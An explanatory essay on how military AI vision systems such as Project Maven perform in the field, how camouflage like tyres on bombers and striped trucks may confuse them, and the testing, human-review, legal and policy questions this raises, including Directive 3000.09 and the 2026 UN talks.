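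Its successor, SABER, focuses on attacking complete systems. DARPA invited proposals for the programme between March and May 2025 (*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2025). It wants a standing "red team" (a group that attacks its own side's equipment to find weaknesses) to test autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, said that nobody has a well-developed way to test AI systems already in the field for such weaknesses.

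According to DARPA's *SABER* programme page, attacks on military AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risk remains largely unknown. The planned exercises address several gaps in the published research. The ground vehicle carries colour cameras and lidar, the aircraft carries colour and thermal cameras, and the red team must consider attacks on more than one sensor, according to DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The team will also receive more information about the systems in some tests than in others, which could show how much less effective an attack is when the attacker can't see the model. AFCEA's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes the team's tools and techniques as still in development.

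## What tests and battlefields have shown about military vision systems

Officials and journalists have described serious failures of military AI in the field since 2017. Most of these failures happened without any attack, and DARPA's view is that nobody has practically demonstrated attacks on these systems there. Since 2023, Russia has also covered or painted some of its equipment, apparently to cause such failures on purpose.

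### How armies use vision models

The United States started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Maven's models search drone video and satellite pictures for objects such as tanks and aircraft. A program called Maven Smart System draws a yellow box around each possible target on the user's screen, and an analyst is responsible for checking the label. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the program can then rank the weapons available for a strike and let the user order the strike. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. If the models miss a vehicle, no box appears, and an analyst with thousands of other images to check may never look at it.

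Other models run on the drone itself. Jamming can cut a drone's radio link as it approaches a target, so some drones can steer themselves for the last few seconds. Ukraine has used one of these since spring 2026, the US-made Hornet, a polystyrene attack drone with a reported price of $6,000. The operator selects an on-screen object, which software may already have flagged, and the drone flies into it. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every strike. Ukrainian drone companies told Military Times that they also leave the final decision to an operator. Some experts think the Hornet can also find and strike targets on its own.

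Camouflage probably matters most while the software is searching for targets. Once an operator has chosen a truck, the drone only has to follow it from one video frame to the next, and bold stripes might make that easier.

### A target recogniser that was confidently wrong

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, gave one of the few official accounts of a failed test. The Air Force had first run an experimental target recognition program on images of one surface-to-surface missile, taken from an oblique angle. It then used a different sensor to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right only about 25% of the time on the new data.

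Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported Simpson's remarks. The 90% in the title was the program's confidence in its answers, not a measured accuracy. Simpson, who said the program "was confidently wrong," found this confidence more worrying than the low accuracy.

Inflated confidence scores matter because operators use them to decide which detections to believe. Suppose the program gives 100 answers, each with a score of 0.9. An operator who trusted the scores would expect 10 mistakes, but at 25% accuracy there would be 75. Raising the minimum score for accepting an answer from 0.5 to 0.8 wouldn't remove any of them.

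Simpson blamed the training data, but the angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change caused the failure. He also didn't give the number of images. The researcher Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot, told Defense One that programs become brittle in this way when too much of their training data comes from one vantage point. Armies often can't fix this by collecting more pictures, because a Chinese or Russian missile is much harder to photograph from every side than a pedestrian. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images.

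### Maven outside the desert

Most of what the public knows about Maven's accuracy comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026. Maven's team first used its models in Somalia, at the end of 2017, where special operations troops found the models so useless that they disconnected them. The models later became more helpful. During one raid, they detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Even so, more than half of their detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book.

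By the time the models worked well enough in deserts, the military wanted to use them elsewhere. Manson told The Wire China in June 2026 that accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine in early 2022, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The models failed to recognise tanks, and they failed to recognise objects in snow. They also failed to tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were useless for checking whether a strike had worked.

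A tank without its turret has a different outline but much the same paint and tracks, so a model that relies on surface appearance and small parts would be expected to confuse it with an intact tank. But the training data contained few tanks of any kind, and that alone could explain the models' mistake.

The US team in Europe collected satellite pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the models on them. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes the team phoning Microsoft and Amazon to demand better algorithms and retraining them overnight. Scores started to recover, though Manson stresses that this took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war. By May 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending Ukraine the locations of possible targets,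 with 267 sent on its busiest day. That is evidence that the system had become useful, but it doesn't show how many of the locations were correct.

Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84%. These figures come from *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, in which the online education company DeepLearning.AI summarizes a 2024 Bloomberg article. The summary doesn't give the number of images, the types of object or the false alarm rate.

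The comparison also leaves out Maven's main advantage, the amount of imagery it can cover. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its pictures. Suppose 1,000 vehicles are spread evenly over an area and analysts have time to examine a tenth of the images. If they spotted 84% of the vehicles in those images, they would find 84. A program that examined every image and spotted 60% of the vehicles would find 600, although someone would have to separate these from its false alarms.

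The Somali figure is the share of detections that were wrong, while the 2024 figure is apparently the share of objects that Maven identified, so these percentages don't establish steady improvement. They all come from the same reporter, so they don't confirm one another. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's own team struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for human performance.

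More recent accounts of Maven's accuracy give no figures. In 2023, the US military began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese ships. By summer 2025, it could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that recognised a Chinese destroyer. But Manson reported in 2026 that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be", and that on a drone boat with only one camera, a drop of sea spray could interrupt tracking. Manson also said that automatic target recognition aboard US drones "has not been successful". The reasons included poor accuracy, late delivery of algorithms, the difficulty of fitting them to many different drones, and some manufacturers' preference for their own software.

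Other assessments are much more positive. CSIS describes exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war, and says the system has "improved dramatically" since then. The comparison is about speed and staffing, though, and CSIS gives no accuracy rate. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the US agency that interprets satellite imagery, argues that computer vision is already mature and that institutions have been slow to adopt it. In Pierson's view, analysts are used to checking everything themselves, and approval processes keep a model at one version when it needs constant updates.

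Yet Pierson agrees with the sceptics about the hardest task, choosing targets. General analysis often requires knowing only that an object is a tank, but choosing a target may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90. The labelled pictures for this need continual updating as the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage, and secrecy rules often prevent developers from seeing the pictures they need.

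### Tyres, painted bombers and other decoys

Satellite pictures from August 2023 showed Russian Tu-95 bombers at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres covering their wings. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base many times. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that Russia wanted to confuse missiles and drones that compare the view from a nose camera with stored pictures of the target. This kind of guidance doesn't depend on a radio signal, so jamming doesn't affect it. Some observers thought the tyres were crude armour.

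American officials came to the same view. In a 2024 DefenseScoop interview, *Why Centcom wants 'self-service' computer vision for warfighters*, Michael Foster, chief data officer of US Central Command, said the "presumed point" of the tyres was to defeat AI that looked for bombers. Schuyler Moore, the command's chief technology officer, called the tyres the best example of why models need rapid updates.

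Moore returned to the subject that September, in a discussion published as CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). Moore said that with tyres on an aircraft's wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone took this as confirmation of its theory. But Moore cited no test in that discussion and didn't mention Russia in that passage, and Foster had called the tyres' purpose presumed. The remarks are good evidence that US officials consider the trick plausible, but they don't establish what Russia intended or whether any missile missed a bomber because of it.

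It is also unclear what kind of software the tyres would have had to fool. A seeker that matches stored pictures may work differently from a trained neural network. Several of the missiles Ukraine had at the time used infrared cameras. To fool those, the tyres would have had to change the aircraft's heat pattern as well as its visible appearance, and rubber lying on a metal wing might do that.

Moore was more concerned with how long it takes to respond. If retraining a model takes six months, the enemy can replace the tyres with something else the next day and the model fails again. Central Command therefore wanted tools that would let ordinary analysts label new pictures and build a working model in seven days or less. Gregory Allen, who chaired the discussion, passed on a colleague's view that Russian tactics in Ukraine change every week, so even seven days might be too long.

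Russia has also tried to make weapons hit the wrong target. At Engels-2, it painted the outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac beside real ones, and at a naval base it painted the outline of a submarine and added a fake conning tower. In 2023, it repainted some ships of its Black Sea fleet, apparently to break up their shapes. Ukraine has used physical decoys even more than Russia has, according to The War Zone.

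Tyres laid on a bomber change its surface but leave most of its outline visible, so they should work best against software that relies on texture. A painted outline has the shape of a bomber but no height and little surface detail, so it should work best against software that relies on shape. Russia used both at the same base, which suggests it didn't know which kind of software it faced or wanted to guard against several. A decoy also has to fool more than one kind of sensor. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that nobody would mistake an inflatable F-35 for a real one unless it also imitated the aircraft's signature and the normal activity around it.

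### The striped trucks

In late May 2026, pictures of Russian army trucks with bold white patterns began to appear on social media, while Ukraine was stepping up drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. The trucks were Ural and KAMAZ heavy models, some with roughly straight stripes and others with curling, leaf-like shapes. Newdick couldn't tell whether the painters had also used black or had only put white over the usual dark green. The pictures don't show how many trucks Russia has painted.

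Everything else about the trucks is inference, some of it well founded. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare specialist at Cornell University, said the paint's purpose was "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting". A Russian military blogger named the Hornet as the drone it was meant to confuse. Both remarks appear in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a report by the broadcaster France 24. The timing also fits this explanation.

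The British navy introduced similar "dazzle" patterns in 1917 to make torpedoes harder to aim. The patterns left a ship visible but made it harder for a submarine crew to estimate its speed and heading. The trucks' paint has to keep a program from recognising a truck at all, so dazzle's success at sea is weak evidence that the paint will work.

Experts disagree about whether the paint works. Geert De Cubber, a Belgian robotics specialist, told RFE/RL that the patterns would "certainly" affect a detector that hadn't been trained on similar ones. He added that developers keep military models narrow on purpose. A model trained to find military buses, for instance, shouldn't label school buses as military. This narrowness protects civilians, but it may also make the model easier to mislead with paint, because it makes the model less likely to recognise unfamiliar versions of a target.

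One of the Russian bloggers who reported the paint thought it unlikely to affect the modern algorithms in attack drones. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, pointed out that Ukrainian drones reportedly also carry thermal cameras. If the drones rely mainly on those, she said, stripes would offer very little protection. The effect depends partly on the paint, which might change how much heat the truck gives off.

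The stripes also make a truck much easier for people to notice. Newdick thinks they are useful only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera. Human observers could cancel almost all of the benefit. As a hypothetical example, suppose software flags 80% of plain trucks, and an operator watching the same video spots 20% of those it misses. Together they find 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 84%. If stripes halve the software's rate to 40% but let the operator spot 70% of the rest, together they find 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%. If nobody is watching the video, the stripes cut detection from 80% to 40%.

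Ukraine can also retrain its models. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, expects any one pattern to have a "brief shelf life", because a model can learn it from thousands of pictures of painted trucks. Ukraine might need fewer photographs if it could produce artificial ones. Russia could then change the pattern, and Ukraine would have to retrain again. Newdick also suggests that Ukraine could train drones to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan warns that a model trained too heavily on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. That is a danger on these roads because military and civilian traffic share them.

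None of these reports from June 2026 includes a measurement of the paint's effect. Newdick wrote that its effectiveness "remains to be seen". The Brave1 spokesman said that Russia was testing new camouflage and Ukraine was adapting, both continuously, but wouldn't discuss specifics. Ukraine could measure the effect by running its detector on video of plain and striped trucks filmed from the same heights. Russia could compare losses per journey if both kinds of truck used the same roads. A video of a burning striped truck would prove little, because a human operator may have chosen the target.

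### Improvised paint and computed patterns

None of the officials or experts quoted in these accounts suggests that Russia optimised its use of tyres, outlines or stripes against a particular model. The tyres and stripes are therefore better evidence about distribution shift than about adversarial attacks. Russian army trucks are usually dark green, so almost any bold pattern would make them look unlike the enemy's training pictures.

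Making a truck look unusual doesn't guarantee that a detector will miss it. Random pixels added to image files greatly reduced the precision of Woo and Lee's detector but had no effect on the Humvee detector that Hartnett and colleagues tested. The effect of stripes could fall anywhere between these results, depending on how varied the Ukrainian training pictures are.

In the public record, unplanned changes have hurt performance at least as much as deliberate ones. Maven's scores fell to between 10% and 30% in Ukraine because of snow and unfamiliar tanks, and the Air Force's program fell to 25% because of a new sensor and viewing angle. The computed wrap on the Peugeot raised YOLOv5's miss rate by only 13 percentage points. The models and measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but an army could still learn a lot about how its vision software might fail by testing it in a new season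 or from a new height.

Maven's suppliers could retrain it for the snow in Ukraine, but deliberate changes are harder to correct for because the enemy can respond. A Russian crew can repaint a truck once a pattern stops working, although the crew may have trouble telling when that happens. If a truck gets through, the pattern might have fooled a drone, or no drone might have passed over the truck.

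## What this means for choosing targets by machine

Target recognition software can miss a target, as it would if stripes stopped a drone from recognising a Russian truck. The army then loses an opportunity to strike and perhaps the lives of its own soldiers. The software can also mark a civilian vehicle as a target, which can lead to civilian deaths.

Researchers who test physical attacks have mostly measured misses. Success rates for hiding attacks count only misses, while average precision combines misses and false alarms in one figure. RAND's operational report left out false targets. The little evidence on creating them is not reassuring. Athalye and colleagues printed a turtle that a classifier usually labelled a rifle, and Wang and colleagues calculated that creating a false road sign is much easier than hiding a real one. Neither result shows how often an attacker could make a drone's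 detector label a bus as a tank.

American policy concentrates on preventing strikes on the wrong target. The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, defined an "unintended engagement" as a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The causes it lists include spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Failing to recognise a camouflaged truck does not count as an unintended engagement, so published success rates for hiding vehicles are of little use in judging the risk of the failure the directive is mainly meant to prevent.

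### How many alerts are right

Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles in a district and 20 of them are military targets. Its detector flags 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other 980 vehicles:

correct alerts = 0.90 × 20 = 18

false alerts = 0.02 × 980 = 19.6

share of alerts that are right = 18 / (18 + 19.6) = 48%

The detector classifies almost 98% of the vehicles correctly, but more than half of those it flags as targets are civilian, because civilian vehicles outnumber targets 49 to 1.

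If camouflage cuts the detection rate to 25%, the detector flags only 5 targets. It still flags 19.6 civilian vehicles, so about 20% of its alerts are correct. Its overall accuracy falls only from 97.8% to 96.5%, so an army that monitored only that figure might not notice the problem.

The army's response to the camouflage might cause the detector to flag more civilian vehicles, though the camouflage itself hasn't. Suppose operators lower the confidence threshold until the detector again finds half of the targets, and the false alarm rate rises to 6%. The detector would then flag 10 targets and about 59 civilian vehicles. Retraining could have a similar effect if the model learns to classify any boldly painted vehicle as military.

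The proportion of targets among the vehicles also matters. If that proportion is k, the detection rate is d and the false alarm rate is f, then

share of alerts that are right = d·k / (d·k + f·(1 − k))

The table compares the district with a road near the front where half of the 1,000 vehicles are military.

| Place | Detection rate | Targets flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Alerts that are right |
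|---|---|---|---|---|
| District, 2% targets | 90% | 18 | 19.6 | 48% |
| District, camouflaged targets | 25% | 5 | 19.6 | 20% |
| Front road, 50% targets | 90% | 450 | 10 | 98% |
| Front road, camouflaged targets | 25% | 125 | 10 | 93% |

With the same software and the same camouflage, four out of five alerts are wrong in one place and one out of fourteen in the other, assuming the false alarm rate stays at 2%. That rate may well be higher near the front, where civilians drive muddy pickups and lorries that resemble military ones.

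### Why a good test score doesn't limit an enemy

A test score is an average over the pictures in the test. If a detector is right on 95% of 10,000 pictures, its long-run accuracy is probably within half a percentage point of 95%, provided future pictures come from the same mix of conditions, which an enemy can change.

Suppose one condition, such as white winter paint seen from the side, makes up a share w of the test pictures. Let e be the error rate in that condition and ē the average error rate over the whole test. The errors made in that condition can't exceed the total, so w × e ≤ ē, and therefore

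e ≤ ē / w

If a detector's average error rate is 5%, its error rate could be as high as 10% in a condition that makes up half of the test, and 100% in a condition that makes up one picture in twenty. A detector could have an error rate of 2% in nineteen equally common conditions and 62% in the twentieth and still average 5%, and an enemy who discovered the twentieth condition could use it every time.

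For a pattern that somebody invents after the test, w is zero and the formula gives no limit. Adding more pictures of the old kinds makes the average more precise but gives no information about the new pattern. Even without an enemy, the Air Force's experimental program was right only about a quarter of the time when the sensor and angle changed.

Testers can instead search for the worst case, as DARPA's red team is supposed to do. The highest error rate they find is only a lower bound on the worst case, because an enemy may find a more effective attack. Outside researchers have repeatedly broken patch defences that had passed their designers' own tests. A certified defence does limit the worst case, but not when a wrap covers the whole truck.

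### What a human reviewer can catch

Armies usually answer these worries by pointing to the person who approves each strike. That person is a safeguard against computed patterns, since most of these patterns, like the wrap on the Peugeot, don't fool people.

How well human review works as a safeguard depends on how carefully the reviewer checks each alert. In the example of the district, suppose a reviewer approves 95% of the correct alerts and rejects 90% of the false ones. About 17 targets and 2 civilian vehicles remain, so 90% of the approved strikes are aimed at real targets. If the reviewer rejects only half of the false alerts, nearly 10 civilian vehicles remain and the share falls to 64%.

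A reviewer who sees only the software's alerts can protect civilians by rejecting false alarms, but can't catch camouflaged targets that the software missed unless somebody also watches the unflagged video. The reviewer may also be looking at the same picture that confused the software. If a vehicle is a blur 20 pixels wide, a person may have no better basis for a decision, and a displayed confidence score of 0.9 may encourage approval without adding any information.

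Time also limits the review. If the district's 38 alerts arrive within an hour, one reviewer has about a minute and a half for each, with no breaks and no time to request a second view.

Experiments have found that people tend to rely too much on automated advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to watch gauges during a simulated flight, and gave some students a computer aid that announced important changes. When the aid failed to announce a change, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. An aid can therefore increase both missed changes and mistaken actions, although students in a laboratory have less reason to be careful than an officer approving a strike.

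In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested a task closer to the military one. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, while those with the least experience of it were slightly averse to its advice. Over-trust levelled off among people who knew the most, so training may help, but a short course could increase over-trust.

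Trained crews have made such mistakes too. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery's software classified a British Tornado jet near the Iraqi border as an incoming missile, and the battery shot it down, killing both men aboard. The British inquiry found that the crew's training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that Patriot operators were trained to trust the software. The Patriot uses radar, so the case is evidence about operators, not about image recognition.

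In 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that he had spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person whom a program called Lavender recommended as a target. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts had to check each target independently. Lavender reportedly used data about people, not pictures, but a reviewer could do little to check a picture in 20 seconds either.

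An army could measure how much its reviewers over-trust the machine by planting known false alarms among the alerts in an exercise and counting how many they approve. Without such a figure, an army that requires a human to approve every strike doesn't know how many wrong strikes its reviewers would stop.

### Lawful targets and lawful disguises

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under the principle of distinction, armies may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target isn't. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, attackers must treat the person as one.

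These duties fall on people, so a commander can't meet them by pointing to a label on a screen. The treaty sets no permitted error rate. It may be lawful to use a detector whose alerts are right 48% of the time to decide where to look more closely, but a commander who knew that figure and struck on the alerts alone would be hard to defend. If the enemy's camouflage has made the alerts less reliable, a second look from another direction might be a feasible precaution.

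Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers can review a shell design once because shells of the same design behave alike. A recognition model may behave differently after each retraining, and the article doesn't specify how large a change requires a new review. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts the principle of distinction as binding and reviews the legality of its weapons under its own rules.

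Article 37 of the treaty also permits ruses of war and gives camouflage and decoys as examples. Striped trucks, tyres on bombers and painted aircraft are therefore lawful, whether they deceive a pilot or a program. The same article forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by leading them to believe that the law protects the deceiver, intending to betray that belief. Pretending to surrender or to be a civilian in order to attack is perfidy. Article 38 separately forbids misuse of the red cross emblem, even if nobody is hurt.

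The drafters probably didn't consider a computed pattern that makes a detector return "ambulance" when any person would see an army truck with odd paintwork. Using such a pattern to drive supplies past a drone isn't perfidy, because it doesn't kill, injure or capture anyone. If an armed vehicle used it to get close and open fire, lawyers would have to decide whether misleading a program counts as inviting an enemy's confidence. Whatever they decided, real ambulances would be in more danger, because an army that had lost soldiers to false ones might stop trusting the label.

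### The case for fielding with limits

Supporters of these weapons can accept that software will sometimes be fooled. They only need to show that a system works acceptably within its limits and better than the alternative, which may be artillery fire or a tired soldier watching a poor video feed. President Trump's memorandum on military AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (The White House, June 2026), says that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians".

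The best-documented attacks help their case because they hide objects, and a weapon that fails to recognise a truck normally doesn't attack it. Limiting where the weapon can attack also has a large effect, as the comparison between the district and the front road shows. So does limiting what it can attack, because far fewer civilian objects resemble a warship or a tank than resemble a lorry. Testing can then concentrate on a few targets in known surroundings, and a human reviewer can catch many of the remaining false alarms.

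These safeguards only work if commanders keep to them. If a rule bars machine targeting in towns, an enemy can move its vehicles into one, and an army that is losing a battle will be tempted to break the rule.

### The case for ruling some uses out

Opponents of choosing targets by machine argue that a commander has a duty to judge what an attack will hit, which requires foreseeing how the weapon will behave. Nobody foresaw that a detector would classify a Peugeot as a snowboard. In *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Arthur Holland Michel distinguishes how consistently a system performs from how well people can anticipate its specific actions. A model that performs consistently in tests can still do something unexpected in the field, because nobody can list every situation it will encounter there.

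Copies of a model also share its mistakes. A soldier who mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher makes one error, but a thousand drones running the same model may all make that error and repeat it until somebody notices.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those used against people. Appearance is a poor guide to whether a person is a lawful target, since a soldier who surrenders or collapses from a wound becomes protected from attack while wearing the same clothes. The ICRC would permit other autonomous weapons, but restrict them to objects that are military by nature and to places without civilians, limit how long and how widely they operate, and require human supervision.

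The two sides agree on more than their public positions suggest, since both would limit where these weapons are used and what types of target they attack. They disagree about whether those limits should be binding, whether machines may ever select people, and whether testing can make a learned model predictable enough. On the last point, the evidence on adaptive attacks supports the opponents wherever civilians are present and the enemy controls how its vehicles look. Their argument is weaker for a weapon that attacks only warships in open sea, where a recognition error is less likely to lead to an attack on a civilian target.

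### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, whose most recent public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions about force, but the directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. It also doesn't ban any particular weapon, as an official told Breaking Defense when the 2023 version came out.

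The directive requires tests to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The armed services must make AI in weapons resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its operators intended, or else stop or request further instructions. The directive leaves one of the department's under secretaries to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

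Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects. A drone that attacks only what its operator has selected would probably count as semi-autonomous, so it would need testing but not the senior officials' approval.

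Approved weapons have to go through both stages of review again if their algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The directive's policy section doesn't define "substantially". A strict reading would make it hard to keep up with an enemy that repaints its trucks every week, while a loose one would let a much-altered model into service under an old approval.

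The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it doesn't seem to cover a program such as Maven, which suggests targets but doesn't fire at them. A false alarm there could still lead to the same strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating the software-run "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system would require a new definition of autonomous weapons.

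The White House memorandum, signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Its call to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" is in tension with its request for standard testing methods and plans for an AI test range. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions, which is a demanding standard for a vision model.

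A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded system into hitting friendly troops or local civilians so that the United States might lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country. An enemy with that aim would want to create false targets, the kind of attack researchers have tested least.

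US Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

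The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. No revised text seems to have become public by early December, though the department may have issued one without announcing it. The Pentagon is also building an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants partly operational by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

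### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. They still have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one country can block a proposal.

The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. A group led by Austria,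 Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The member states instead told a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding whether that instrument will be binding.

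The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. On 24 November its president, Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

The experts' draft could still matter for vision systems if it limited target type, place and duration, or required tests against an enemy who adapts. But the group also works by consensus, so the states that blocked a treaty mandate can block those provisions. Until states adopt something new, the existing laws of war and each country's own policies apply.
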